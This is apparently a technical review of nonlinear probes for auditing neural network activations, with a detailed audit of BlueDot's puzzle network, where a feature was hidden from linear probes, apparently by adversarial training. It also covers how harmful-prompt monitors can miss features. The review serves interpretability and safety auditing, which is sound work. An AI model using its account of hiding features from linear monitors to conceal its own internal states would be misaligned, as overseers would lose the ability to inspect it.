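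The argument is much weaker for layers before the last one, and most audits probe those layers. Activations there still pass through nonlinear steps, and two models can give identical outputs even though no affine map connects their middle layers. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries, which could justify richer probes. Individual coordinates can also matter more in these layers, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating the activations just before a ReLU generally changes what the network computes in a way that no adjustment of the later weights can undo. In such a layer, a probe restricted to a few products of individual coordinates might be sensible. Even at the last layer, the theorem is only about which probes are independent of coordinates, and it gives no reason to expect that networks store features in quadratic form.

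### Gains over linear probes

Lee and Kondor's main test on language models used subject–verb agreement. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number and tense, and ran them on the activations of a subject and a verb taken from different sentences. The task was to decide from the 60 scores whether the two words agreed in number. They agree if both are singular or both are plural, so this is an XOR-like problem. The table gives the AUC on held-out pairs for three sizes of Pythia.

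| Parameters in the model | Linear | Full quadratic | Linear plus one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

Adding one product term to the linear probe raised its score by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full quadratic probe could represent the same solution but did worse because it overfitted. It fitted weights for 1,830 squares and products on 4,000 training pairs, and its AUC on those pairs was at least 0.995 in every model.

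These gains show that a quadratic probe can combine two facts when the label depends on their product. They don't show that Pythia stores agreement quadratically, since Lee and Kondor constructed the label from two words that had never been in the same sentence. The earlier linear probes had also found the relevant directions beforehand. Given the two raw activations instead, a linear probe scored 0.64 to 0.68, and a probe with products scored only 0.69 to 0.72.

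Safety monitoring has labels with the same structure. Lee and Kondor looked for mismatches between request and response, where a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A linear probe on two scores, one for the risk of the request and one for refusal, had an AUC of 0.906. A probe that included the product of the two scores had an AUC of 0.976.

Oldfield and colleagues tested polynomial probes on a more ordinary label, whether a prompt is harmful. Their truncated polynomial classifier begins with a trained linear probe, freezes it, and adds a quadratic term built from 64 weighted squares. It then adds higher-degree terms in the same way, up to degree 5. Because each term only adjusts the score so far, a monitor can compute the later terms only for prompts that the linear probe leaves in doubt.

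The classifiers were trained on WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, using activations averaged over each prompt's tokens. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts flagged with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful. Across four language models, the full classifier's test F1 was 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's. With Gemma 3, for example, F1 rose from 88.03 to 88.86. The improvement depended on rank, since classifiers with a single square per degree did not reliably beat a linear probe.

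Some kinds of harm showed larger gains than the averages. At one layer of Gemma 3, accuracy on prompts about individuals' private information rose from 69.1% to 79.0%, and most of the improvement came from the quadratic term. On social stereotypes and discrimination, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 76.3%, but the quadratic term contributed only 1.3 points. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 80 prompts, so each gain would amount to seven or eight more prompts classified correctly. The linear probe already caught about two-thirds of the harmful prompts in both categories, so the polynomial terms refined a boundary it had mostly found.

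## Radial probes

A radial probe predicts an activation's label solely from its distance to a chosen centre in activation space. The simplest kind uses a single threshold and labels activations positive if they lie within some radius, or, in the reverse version, if they lie beyond it. A band probe uses two thresholds and labels activations positive only if their distance falls between them.

A threshold probe with a fixed centre can hardly overfit because it has two parameters, compared with 2,145 for a full quadratic probe on 64 coordinates. But it fails if the auditor chooses the wrong centre, includes too many irrelevant coordinates, or measures the coordinates in unsuitable units.

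### One threshold

Call the centre c and the distance r. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

r² = |h − c|² = |h|² − 2c·h + |c|²

where |h|² is the sum of the squared coordinates. This is a quadratic score whose matrix A has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rule "yes if r is less than R" is the same as "yes if R² − r² is positive", so a quadratic probe can do whatever a single threshold does.

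The formula also shows how to learn the centre from data. The auditor adds |h|² as an input to a logistic regression, which gives the score a|h|² + w·h + b. If a isn't zero, this score depends only on the distance from the point −w/(2a). The probe has d + 2 parameters, and fitting it is a convex problem. The probe is practically linear when a is close to zero, so the auditor should compare its performance with a linear probe's before concluding that distance matters.

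The result about class means implies that a radial probe beats the constant guess under log loss exactly when the classes differ in mean activation or mean squared length. If the mean activations are equal, the probe can only use a difference in total variance. It would therefore miss a feature that increases the variance along one axis and decreases it by the same amount along another, though a full quadratic probe would find it.

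One common test looks radial but isn't. A nearest-centroid classifier computes the mean of each class and assigns every activation to the class whose mean is closer. Subtracting the two squared distances gives

|h − m₀|² − |h − m₁|² = 2(m₁ − m₀)·h + constant

A nearest-centroid rule assigns an activation h to the class whose mean is closer. The |h|² terms cancel when the two squared distances are compared, so the rule is linear. *One axis and two features* applied this rule to the hidden feature in BlueDot's puzzle, got an accuracy of 0.495, and concluded that the texts with the feature have no common centre. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because when the two class means nearly coincide, the rule's accuracy is near chance even if one class forms a ball around the shared mean and the other surrounds it.

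### A band

Suppose class A lies evenly on a circle of radius 1 in the plane. Half of class B sits at the centre of that circle, and the other half lies evenly on a circle of radius √2.

| Points | r² | −(r² − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| All of class A | 1 | 0 |
| Half of class B | 0 | −1 |
| Half of class B | 2 | −1 |

Both classes have their mean at the centre. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius r have a variance of r²/2 in each coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. For class A, the variance is therefore ½. For class B, it is the average of 0 and 1, which is also ½. Because the classes have equal means and equal covariances, linear and quadratic probes can do no better under log loss than give every point the same probability, so the feature is hidden from them.

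A band around radius 1 separates the classes perfectly. The score in the table's last column is 0 throughout class A and −1 throughout class B. With a cut-off at −½, the probe classifies points at distances between 0.54 and 1.31 as class A. The score is a polynomial of degree 4, since expanding it gives a term in r⁴. Degree 3 wouldn't be enough, because every product of three coordinates averages zero in both classes.

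As with XOR, the feature is hidden under log loss but detectable under some other measures. The rule "class A if r is more than 0.5" classifies all of class A and half of class B correctly, so its accuracy is 75% if the classes are equally common. The score h₁² has an AUC of about 0.65 because it ranks every class A point above the half of class B at the centre, and ranks the class A point higher in about 31% of pairs with the other half.

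Using r instead of r² as the input also changes the result. The average distance is 1 in class A and 0.71 in class B, so a logistic regression on r beats the constant guess. Its AUC is still exactly 0.5, because half of class B is nearer to the centre than class A and half is farther away. A histogram of distances for each class would show this pattern, and auditors should plot one before relying on any single score.

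For a fixed centre, the auditor can fit a band by logistic regression on r² and r⁴, where r is the distance from the centre. This takes three weights, including the intercept, whereas a full polynomial of degree 4 in 64 coordinates takes 814,385. The small probe is practical only if the auditor can guess the centre, because fitting the centre and the band together is not a convex problem. Bands matter when a network stores different values at different distances from a centre, as some recurrent networks do.

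A radial probe can also measure distance from a curve. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature* describes networks trained to store "mentions a country" in three reserved coordinates of a layer. In one network, texts with the feature lie on an inner spherical shell and the rest on an outer one. In another, the two groups lie at different distances from a helix. The paper's probe classifies a point by whether its distance is above or below the midpoint of the two target distances. It had an AUC above 0.99 in both final networks, while linear probes on the whole layer scored 0.62 and 0.60. Squared distance from a helix isn't a quadratic function of the activation, because the nearest point on the curve changes as the activation moves. The author had chosen the helix in advance, and an auditor who didn't know its shape could hardly have built this probe.

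### Too many coordinates

A radial probe weights every coordinate equally, so irrelevant coordinates can obscure the relevant ones. Suppose a layer has 64 coordinates and stores a feature in two of them. In that plane, r² is 1 for every input with the feature and 2 for every input without it, so distance separates the classes perfectly. The other 62 coordinates contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

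In the full space, the squared distance from the centre includes 62 squared noise terms, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Their sum has a standard deviation of √124, or about 11.1. The difference between the sums for two inputs has a standard deviation of √248, or about 15.7, while the feature contributes a difference of only 1. The chance that an input with the feature lies closer to the centre than one without it is therefore about 0.525.

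With 1,000 test inputs in each class, an AUC of 0.525 is only about two standard deviations above chance. A smaller audit would probably report a null result. More training data wouldn't improve the score, because the probe can't exclude the 62 noisy coordinates. A full quadratic probe could set their weights to zero, but it would need enough data to fit its 2,145 parameters.

The auditor therefore has to find the relevant subspace before measuring distance. In BlueDot's puzzle, *One axis and two features* first used the length of the whole 64-number activation to predict the hidden feature. The AUC was 0.21, or 0.79 if shorter activations are taken to indicate the feature. The squared position along a single well-chosen axis had an AUC of 0.976. Dilution may not explain the whole difference, because these activations come straight after a ReLU. None of their coordinates is negative, so length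 is measured from a point at the edge of the cloud of activations.

Another solution, *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission*, used the labels to find a plane. It trained a probe that reduces the 64 coordinates to two weighted sums and passes these to a small neural network. The probe was 97.3% accurate, slightly better than a similar network given all 64 coordinates. Distance from a centre in this plane predicted the feature with 94.8% accuracy. An earlier attempt with principal component analysis gave an unclear picture because the other seven features also contribute to the spread.

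A layer may hold information about a feature outside the subspace that contains its radial code. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* describes a network trained to encode sentiment in two coordinates of the change from one layer to the next. Positive texts lie on a circle and negative texts at its centre, so a linear probe on these two coordinates can't detect sentiment. However, a linear probe on all 64 coordinates of the change could detect it. To show that a feature is hidden from linear probes, an auditor has to test the probes on the full state.

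### Units and learned metrics

Stretching one coordinate can change which of two points is closer to the centre. Suppose the inputs with a feature lie on a circle of radius 1, those without it lie on a circle of radius 2, and we multiply the first coordinate by 3. The inner point (1, 0) moves to (3, 0), while the outer point (0, 2) stays where it is. The inner point is now farther from the centre, and no threshold on distance separates the classes.

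A radial probe has no separate weights that could compensate for a change of coordinates, so it isn't among the coordinate-independent families that Lee and Kondor identified. Distances also depend on the choice of coordinates within a subspace that an auditor has learned. In the puzzle submission, the two learned axes met at 61 degrees and had unequal lengths, so the author made them perpendicular and equally long before measuring any distances. The network's own boundary for the feature was an ellipse, which may partly explain why distance was less accurate than the more flexible probe.

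A Mahalanobis distance deals with scale by including a matrix M in the formula:

r² = (h − c)ᵀM(h − c)

If the matrix M has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the distance is ordinary Euclidean distance. The classic choice for M is the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between coordinates. Any invertible linear change to the activations then leaves the distances the same.

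The classic choice does little to reduce dilution because it doesn't use the labels. In the example with 62 noisy coordinates, the coordinates already have similar variances, so rescaling raises the AUC only from 0.525 to about 0.53 if the two classes are equally common.

In a learned metric, M is trained to predict the labels, so irrelevant directions can get a weight of zero. One way to train M is to set M = BᵀB, as Hewitt and Manning did for parse trees, and learn a B with only a few rows. With two rows and 64 coordinates, B has 128 weights. A threshold on the resulting distance is a quadratic probe whose nonzero eigenvalues all have the same sign. A band of distances can separate classes that no quadratic probe can.

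Whether a radial probe can detect the XOR pattern depends on its metric. All four points have a squared length of 2, so adding |h|² as an input doesn't help, and an ordinary radial probe does no better than a linear one, wherever its centre is. But a metric that measures only h₁ + h₂ gives a squared distance of 0 for both points with the feature and 4 for both points without it.

### Kernel probes

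A kernel is a function that measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel, is

K(h, c) = exp(−|h − c|² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 when h is at c and falls towards 0 as h moves away, at a rate set by the width σ. A kernel probe adds up many of these bumps:

score = α₁K(h, c₁) + α₂K(h, c₂) + … + αₙK(h, cₙ)

The centres are usually the training activations. In the example of the circles, narrow bumps with positive weights at the class A points and negative weights at the class B points would trace the band without anyone specifying the band's centre or radius. But the probe then has one weight per training example, which is usually enough to fit random labels perfectly. Because each bump depends on distance, irrelevant coordinates and unsuitable units cause the same problems as before.

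White and colleagues brought the Gaussian kernel to the structural probe, which predicts how far apart two words are in a sentence's parse tree. Instead of comparing each word with a fixed centre, their probe compares the two words with each other. The squared distance between words i and j is

2 − 2 exp(−|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² / 2σ²)

so it can never exceed 2, however far apart the words are in the tree. A different nonlinear kernel, the sigmoid, recovered fewer tree links than the original probe in all six languages. White and colleagues concluded that the Gaussian kernel's particular form was responsible for its success, rather than nonlinearity in general.

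White and colleagues' explanation is that the Gaussian kernel resembles attention, the operation that sets how much one word's activation influences another's in BERT. An attention weight grows with the exponential of the dot product of two activations, after each is multiplied by a matrix. If all the transformed activations have length 1, the Gaussian kernel is proportional to an exponential of the same kind. But attention uses two different matrices where the probe uses one, and the lengths need not be 1. The activations also came from BERT's last layer, which feeds no further attention. White and colleagues reply that each layer adds to the previous one's output, so the last layer should keep much of the earlier structure. The resemblance is suggestive, but they didn't test the explanation by intervening on the model.

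*Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) turned this into a radial probe in the strict sense. The probe gives each word a single number, exp(−|Bh|² / 2σ²), which depends only on the transformed activation's distance from zero. The predicted tree distance between two words is the difference between their numbers. Using one number per word is very restrictive for a parse tree. If three words all depend on a fourth, each pair is two links apart, but no three numbers can all differ from one another by 2.

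The most prominent recent kernel method also learns its metric. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that researchers used it to look for 512 concepts in language models, including moods, fears and personas such as "conspiracy theorist". For that persona, they trained the method on 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding a concept and steering a model towards it took less than a minute on one graphics processor. The study appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

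The method uses a recursive feature machine, which starts by fitting a kernel probe with ordinary distance and the training activations as centres. It then computes the probe's gradient at each activation, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself gives a new matrix M, which weights directions by how much they affect the score. The algorithm refits the probe using M to measure distance and repeats the process, usually for eight rounds. The top eigenvectors of the final M are the directions that matter most for the concept.

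*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, compared the method with linear probes on seven benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores for each probe at its best single layer in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark and what the probe detects | Kernel | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
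| HaluEval, invented answers to questions | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| HaluEval, invented content in general | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.244 |
| FAVA, invented content | 0.614 | 0.603 | 0.235 |
| HaluEval-Wild, types of risky query | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.658 |
| AgentHarm, harmful requests | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| ToxicChat, toxic content | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| TruthGen, untruthful content | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

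The kernel probe beat both linear probes on four benchmarks, and linear regression beat it on the other three. The kernel probe's leads on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild were smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. Logistic regression had two very low scores, perhaps partly because Beaglehole and colleagues left it at its default settings but tuned the other two probes. The kernel probe's clearest win came on AgentHarm with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where it scored 0.850, compared with 0.731 for the better linear probe. On ToxicChat, linear regression beat the kernel probe with all three language models tested.

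Beaglehole and colleagues got better results on most benchmarks by combining layers. For the smaller Llama model, the best combination that included a kernel probe beat the best all-linear one by at most 0.042 and tied it on HaluEval-Wild. One of the strongest combinations takes one direction from the kernel probe at each layer and fits a linear regression to the activations' projections onto these directions. The detector is therefore linear in the activations, so its success is evidence that the kernel method finds good directions, not that the network stores the concepts in curved form.

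Beaglehole and colleagues interpret their results as support for the linear representation hypothesis. They could shift a model's output from English to Mandarin, or from prose to verse, by adding one fixed direction at each layer. They acknowledge that earlier work had found exceptions to the hypothesis, but their benchmarks provide no clear example of a concept that a kernel probe can detect but a linear probe cannot. With the smaller Llama model, the single-layer kernel probe never outscored the better linear probe by more than 0.052.

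## A complete audit of one small model

Several people who solved BlueDot's puzzle published their work, so we can follow one audit from the first probe to the last intervention. BlueDot asked entrants to find the one feature that a particular layer doesn't store as a direction, explain how the layer stores it, and train a network with a stranger representation. The first two tasks make up the audit. About 150 people sent in correct solutions, so the feature wasn't very hard to find for people who knew there was something to look for.

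### The network

The encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small, freely available language model. It produces a list of 384 numbers for each token, then averages these lists to get 384 numbers for the whole text. BlueDot kept the encoder frozen and trained only the five-layer network on top of it. The first four layers end in a ReLU, and the fifth produces eight probabilities, one for each feature: number, question, color, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. The network predicts each feature separately, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. For "Should I eat pizza?", the probabilities for "question" and "food" should both be high.

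The audited layer produces 64 numbers for each text. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature* identifies this layer as the output of the third ReLU, which is hidden layer 2 in solutions that count layers from zero.

The network in the puzzle labels every feature with more than 95% accuracy, so the audited layer must contain the information it needs. In most audits, it is uncertain whether that information is present. Here, if a probe scores at chance on that layer, the probe has missed something.

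### Finding the feature

*One axis and two features* trained two probes for each feature on the 64 numbers, a linear probe (logistic regression) and an MLP probe (a small neural network that can learn curved boundaries). For seven of the features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the MLP probe 0.987.

The other seven features serve as positive controls, which are features known to be present and used to check that an audit can detect them. The same linear method read all seven almost perfectly from the same layer, so a bug or a badly chosen layer is an unlikely explanation for the failure on "country". The reported label counts cover 1,500 texts, 746 of which mention a country. On a test set of that size, random scores would produce AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.015, so the 0.487 for "country" is within one standard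 deviation of 0.5, the value expected by chance.

The author then looked for an explanation, starting with those that were easiest to test. The first was that "country" might follow from two of the other labels. For example, if a text mentioned a country exactly when it mentioned either a food or a person but not both, later layers could work out "country" from those two labels, and the audited layer wouldn't need to store it separately. The author compared the country labels with the XOR, AND and OR of all 21 pairs of the other seven labels. The best of these 63 combinations agreed with the country label on 51.2% of texts, which is no better than guessing. This test needed only the labels, not activations or probes. It rules out the simplest combinations but doesn't cover those of three or more labels.

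Next the author plotted the activations along their leading principal components. Texts that mention a country lay closer to the middle of the cloud than the others, which suggested that distance from a centre might matter. The nearest-centroid rule, which is a linear probe, scored 0.495, while the length of the activation, with shorter activations counted as mentioning a country, had an AUC of 0.79. Distance clearly mattered, but some directions seemed to matter more than others.

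### From a quadratic fit to a single axis

A quadratic probe can weight directions differently. A logistic regression on the top eight principal components and their squares and products, with 45 parameters in total, had an AUC of 0.973. The AUC was 0.86 with two components and levelled off at 0.99 with about twelve.

*BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* reports a finding that helps explain the levelling off. For nearly every text, 53 of the layer's 64 coordinates are negative before the ReLU, which sets them to zero. Texts therefore differ almost entirely in the other 11 coordinates, so a dozen principal components can capture nearly all the variation. This also made principal component analysis safer than it would be in a layer with many large, irrelevant directions.

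The eight eigenvalues of the fitted matrix were −8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and 0.70. The first is negative and more than three times as large in magnitude as any other, so a text scores highest near the middle of a single axis. The squared position on this axis alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.972 for the full fit.

To find out what else the axis might represent, the author converted it back into the original 64 coordinates and measured the cosine of the angle between it and the linear probe for each of the other features. The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.87 for "food", an angle of about 29 degrees, and the next largest was 0.38, for "number".

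The author then replaced the fitted axis with the food probe's direction. Squared position along that direction had an AUC of 0.976 for "country", higher than the fitted axis and about as high as the full quadratic probe. This is strong evidence for the shared axis, because the food probe was trained without country labels. An auditor could have found the feature by squaring the scores of the seven successful linear probes and checking each against the country labels.

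The two features are almost uncorrelated across the 1,500 texts, so a correlation between them can't explain this result. Of these texts, 365 mention both a food and a country, 386 mention only a food, 381 mention only a country and 368 mention neither.

### Three descriptions of one arrangement

Three published solutions give different descriptions of how the layer stores "country", but the first two describe the same arrangement. *One axis and two features* describes it as the magnitude of the position along the food axis, *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* as a pure XOR with food, and *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* as a bullseye in a plane. Four points on a line can show that the first two are equivalent.

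| Position on the axis | Food | Country | Magnitude | Position × food sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | no | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | no | 3 | 3 |

The food sign in the last column is 1 for texts that mention food and −1 for texts that don't. It matches the sign of the position, so a linear probe can detect food with a threshold at 0. The country texts are at −1 and 1, and the others are at −3 and 3. Both pairs average 0, so the best logistic probe for "country" gives every text the same probability. But the magnitude of the position is 1 for every country text and 3 for every other text, so a threshold at 2 on the magnitude separates them.

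The XOR appears when we look at the two food groups separately. The country text is further to the right among the texts without food, and further to the left among the texts with food. We call a text "right-hand" if it is further to the right within its own food group, as the texts at −1 and 3 are. A text then mentions a country exactly when it either mentions food or is right-hand, but not both.

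This doesn't conflict with the 63 comparisons that found no match between "country" and combinations of the seven other labels, because the second input to this XOR is a position inside the network, which none of those labels records.

Multiplying each text's position by its food sign undoes the XOR. This moves the points at −3 and −1 to 3 and 1, where a single threshold works for all the texts. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* did this with the real activations. It found the axis that separates country texts from the others within the food groups, multiplied each text's position on that axis by the food sign, and raised a linear probe's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93. The last two columns of the table are identical because multiplying a number by its own sign gives its magnitude.

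Fitting one linear probe to the texts with food and another to the texts without it would also have revealed the feature. The first probe's threshold would be at 2 and the second's at −2. An auditor who didn't suspect food in particular could split the texts by each of the seven other labels in turn. That would take 14 probes, each using as little compute as the one that failed.

In two of the solutions, the linear probe for "country" did worse than guessing, with accuracies of 0.43 and about 0.445. A linear probe's accuracy can differ from 50% even when the class means are equal, as with the XOR points, and small chance patterns in the training data can push it below 50%.

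### What the plane adds

*BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* arrived at the bullseye description through a different kind of search. The aim was to plot the layer and see its shape, so the first step was to remove as many dimensions as possible. A nonlinear probe, penalized for each coordinate it used, could predict "country" with 96.3% accuracy from seven coordinates, nearly matching the 96.7% it got from all 64, but seven dimensions were still too many to plot.

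The probe that reached 97.3% reduces the activation to two weighted sums. A version with only one sum reached 94.7%, so the single axis is a very good approximation, but the second dimension roughly halves the errors, from 5.3% to 2.7% of texts.

In this plane, the country texts form four small clusters around the centre, and the other texts lie further out in the same directions. A text's direction from the centre depends on its food and sentiment labels. A probe given only this direction was 98.3% accurate for "food" and 98.0% for "sentiment", but only 46.3% for "country", so a probe for "country" needs the distance from the centre.

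For a simplified version of the plane, we give each text a second coordinate, whose sign gives the sentiment label. Country texts are at (±1, ±1) and the others at (±3, ±3), so there are four inner points and four outer ones. If we look only at the first coordinate, the eight points collapse onto −3, −1, 1 and 3, as in the table. The paper compares this to looking at a dartboard edge-on, where the bullseye becomes a short segment in the middle of a line.

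The simplified plane suggests that the second coordinate helps because a probe makes fewer mistakes with two noisy measurements of the same distance than with one. Suppose noise moves an outer text from (3, 3) to (1.8, 3). Its first coordinate is now on the country side of the threshold at 2, so a probe that uses only that coordinate gets the text wrong. But its second coordinate is still 3, and the text is still much further from the centre than any country text.

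The quadratic fit already contained some evidence of this. Its second eigenvalue, −2.58, was smaller than the first but had the same sign, so the score also fell with distance along a second axis. The conclusion in *One axis and two features* that all the information about "country" lies on the food axis was therefore slightly too strong.

### Whether the network uses the plane

*BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* tested whether the network relies on this pattern by editing activations at the audited layer and running the rest of the network on the result. Each activation has a position in the plane and a remainder in the other 62 dimensions. The first edit moved activations to positions all over the plane while keeping the remainder fixed. The network predicted a country when the position was inside an elliptical region around the centre, and no country when it was outside.

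Moving a text straight towards the centre or straight away from it mainly affects the network's country prediction. Moving texts without a country inward flipped that prediction in 82.1% of cases, and moving country texts outward flipped it in 99.2%. The other seven predictions changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases.

The difference between the two rates may come from the shape of the boundary. A point at a moderate distance from the centre can be inside or outside an ellipse, depending on its direction, so some texts moved inward may not have crossed the boundary. A text moved far enough outward will leave the ellipse in any direction.

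In another edit, the author removed all the information in the plane by moving every text to the average position there, leaving the other 62 dimensions unchanged. The network's accuracy on "country" fell to 0.501, while its accuracy on each of the other features fell by at most about two percentage points.

The author concludes that no usable copy of "country" remains outside the plane. This fairly describes what the network can use, but the activations could still contain a copy that the network ignores. The average position is probably close to the centre of the bullseye, where the network predicts a country. If it did so for every text, it would be right about half the time, whatever the other 62 dimensions contained. A new probe trained on those dimensions would better test whether any information is left there.

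The direction within the plane encodes food and sentiment, yet the network could still predict both almost as well without it, so the layer must contain other copies of them. This counts against an explanation in *One axis and two features*, which treats the shared axis as superposition and suggests that the network combined the two features because it was running out of directions. Even the 11 active coordinates have room for eight separate directions, and the network evidently had space to store food more than once.

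These edits all used a plane chosen by a probe, which might not be the plane the network relies on most. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* also looked for that plane without a probe or labels. For each text, it calculated the gradient of the country output, which is the direction in which the output changes fastest. If the output depended only on position in some plane, every gradient would lie in that plane. Two dimensions contained 97.3% of the variation in the gradients.

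The probe's plane and the gradient plane had an overlap of 0.757, where identical planes score 1 and random planes in 64 dimensions score about 0.18. That random score is what we'd get if the overlap were a kind of average cosine, in which case the two planes are about 41 degrees apart, much closer than chance but not very close. Some of this gap may be harmless. Since 53 coordinates are zero for nearly every text, the weights a probe gives them hardly affect its predictions, but they still tilt its plane.

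Overlap with the gradient plane also explained why some of the trained probes were better than others. The best had overlaps of 0.68 to 0.76, while the weaker ones had overlaps of around 0.33 and captured only part of the pattern. An auditor who trained only one probe could have ended up with a weak one and seen less clearly how the layer stores "country".

*Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* tested causation with a different method, activation patching, which replaces part of one input's activation with the corresponding part of another's. The team chose which part to replace using Distributed Alignment Search, which trains a direction so that swapping positions along it changes the network's output as a hypothesis predicts. The search found a single coordinate, and patching it flipped the network's outputs. In the four-point example, this would be like moving a text at 3, which mentions food but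 no country, to the position of a text at 1. The network should then predict a country.

The two sets of interventions support each other. Patching shows that one axis is enough to change the country output, and the gradients show that nearly all of the output's sensitivity lies in two dimensions.

### How one layer hides the feature and the next recovers it

The "country" feature is hidden from linear probes only at the audited layer. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* fitted a linear probe for each feature at each layer. Accuracy for "country" was 0.99 at the layer before the audited one, 0.43 at the audited layer and 0.96 at the layer after it. Accuracy for every other feature was above 0.97 at the audited layer.

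*BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* probed the audited layer's 64 numbers both before and after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, a linear probe could still read "country" well. Almost all of the linear signal was in the 53 coordinates that are negative for nearly every text. A linear probe on those 53 alone was 98.1% accurate, while one on the other 11 was 47.6% accurate.

Suppose one of these 53 coordinates is −1 for texts that mention a country and −2 for texts that don't. A linear probe can separate −1 from −2, but the ReLU turns both into 0. When this happens in all 53 coordinates, the linear copy of "country" disappears in a single step.

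The bullseye is a second copy of the same information, and the ReLU didn't create it. Classifying texts by their distance from the centre was already 93.1% accurate before the ReLU, compared with 94.8% after it. Both copies must go back at least one layer further. Only weighted sums and constants separate the previous layer's output from these 64 numbers, and they can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points but can't turn a linear copy into a bullseye.

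The next layer makes "country" linear again. Two ReLU units illustrate this for the four points on a line. One computes x − 1 and the other −x − 1, where x is the position on the axis, and each turns negative results into zero.

| Position | Country | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 2 | 0 | 2 |

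The first unit responds only to points far to the right, and the second only to points far to the left. Their sum is 0 for the country texts and 2 for the others. A linear probe on this layer can add the two units and put a threshold at 1.

The real network works in much the same way in the plane, but with more units. Each of the 16 units in the next layer that matter most for "country" corresponds to a line across the plane. The unit is inactive on the side of the line that contains the centre, and on the other side its output grows with distance from the line. The active sides face outward in different directions, so a text far from the centre in any direction activates some of the units, and their total output approximates its distance from the centre. The network's boundary is an ellipse instead of a circle because the lines are unevenly spaced around the centre.

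Ordinary training seems unlikely to have produced this arrangement, because the network has a good linear copy of "country", destroys it, and rebuilds it one layer later, with no obvious benefit to accuracy. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* suggests that the cause was adversarial training, in which a linear classifier learns to read the feature from a layer while the network learns to prevent it. A result from the third task fits this explanation. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature* trained a similar network to predict the eight labels, with three coordinates of the layer reserved but no penalty for linear readability, and a linear probe on the same layer had an AUC above 0.999 for "country". The puzzle shows that a network can store and use a feature this way, but it gives little reason to think that networks often do so under ordinary training.

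The audit also shows how much an auditor can gain from probing neighbouring layers. An auditor who ran a linear probe only on the audited layer would have reported that "country" was absent. Linear probes on the layers before and after it would have exposed the mistake without any quadratic terms or learned planes, and so would a linear probe on the audited layer's values before the ReLU.

The score from the later layer is more useful because that layer receives only the audited layer's output. If a probe can read "country" there, the audited layer must contain it. A high score at the earlier layer followed by chance at the audited one could instead mean that the network had discarded the feature. This inference from the later layer doesn't carry over directly to a single token's activation in a language model, because attention can bring in information from earlier tokens between layers.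 A feature that is missing from a token's activation at one layer and present at the next may have been stored at another token.

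## Do language models store features that linear probes miss?

Linear probes missed "country" at one layer of BlueDot's network, probably because somebody trained the network to hide it. Auditors of language models need to know how often this happens unintentionally. Researchers have published several examples of "non-linear" features, but a linear probe could read most of them at least partly, and some very well.

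### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis has a weak form, that networks store some concepts as directions in activation space, and a strong form, that they store every concept this way. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) take this distinction from Smith and argue against the strong form in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, though they accept that there is plenty of evidence for the weak form. An auditor could treat the failure of a well-run linear probe as proof that a network doesn't store a concept only if the strong form were true.

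Researchers also disagree about whether a feature has to be a single direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states the hypothesis in terms of linear subspaces, which can have several dimensions.

One argument for linear storage is that each unit in a network begins by computing a weighted sum, so it can immediately read a feature stored as a direction. A feature stored as distance from a centre takes more computation. BlueDot's network needed a set of units with weights pointing in different directions to read "country".

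Much of the evidence from trained models fits the view that features lie along single directions, where linear probes can find them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists features that earlier researchers found this way in models trained only to predict the next token, including the positions of pieces on an Othello board, whether a statement is true, longitude and latitude, and people's years of birth and death. Adding a direction to the activations, called steering, can also change a model's behavior in the expected way, for example by making its answers more positive. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the activations with and without the target behavior are better separated. That suggests the geometry a linear probe measures also affects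 the model's behavior.

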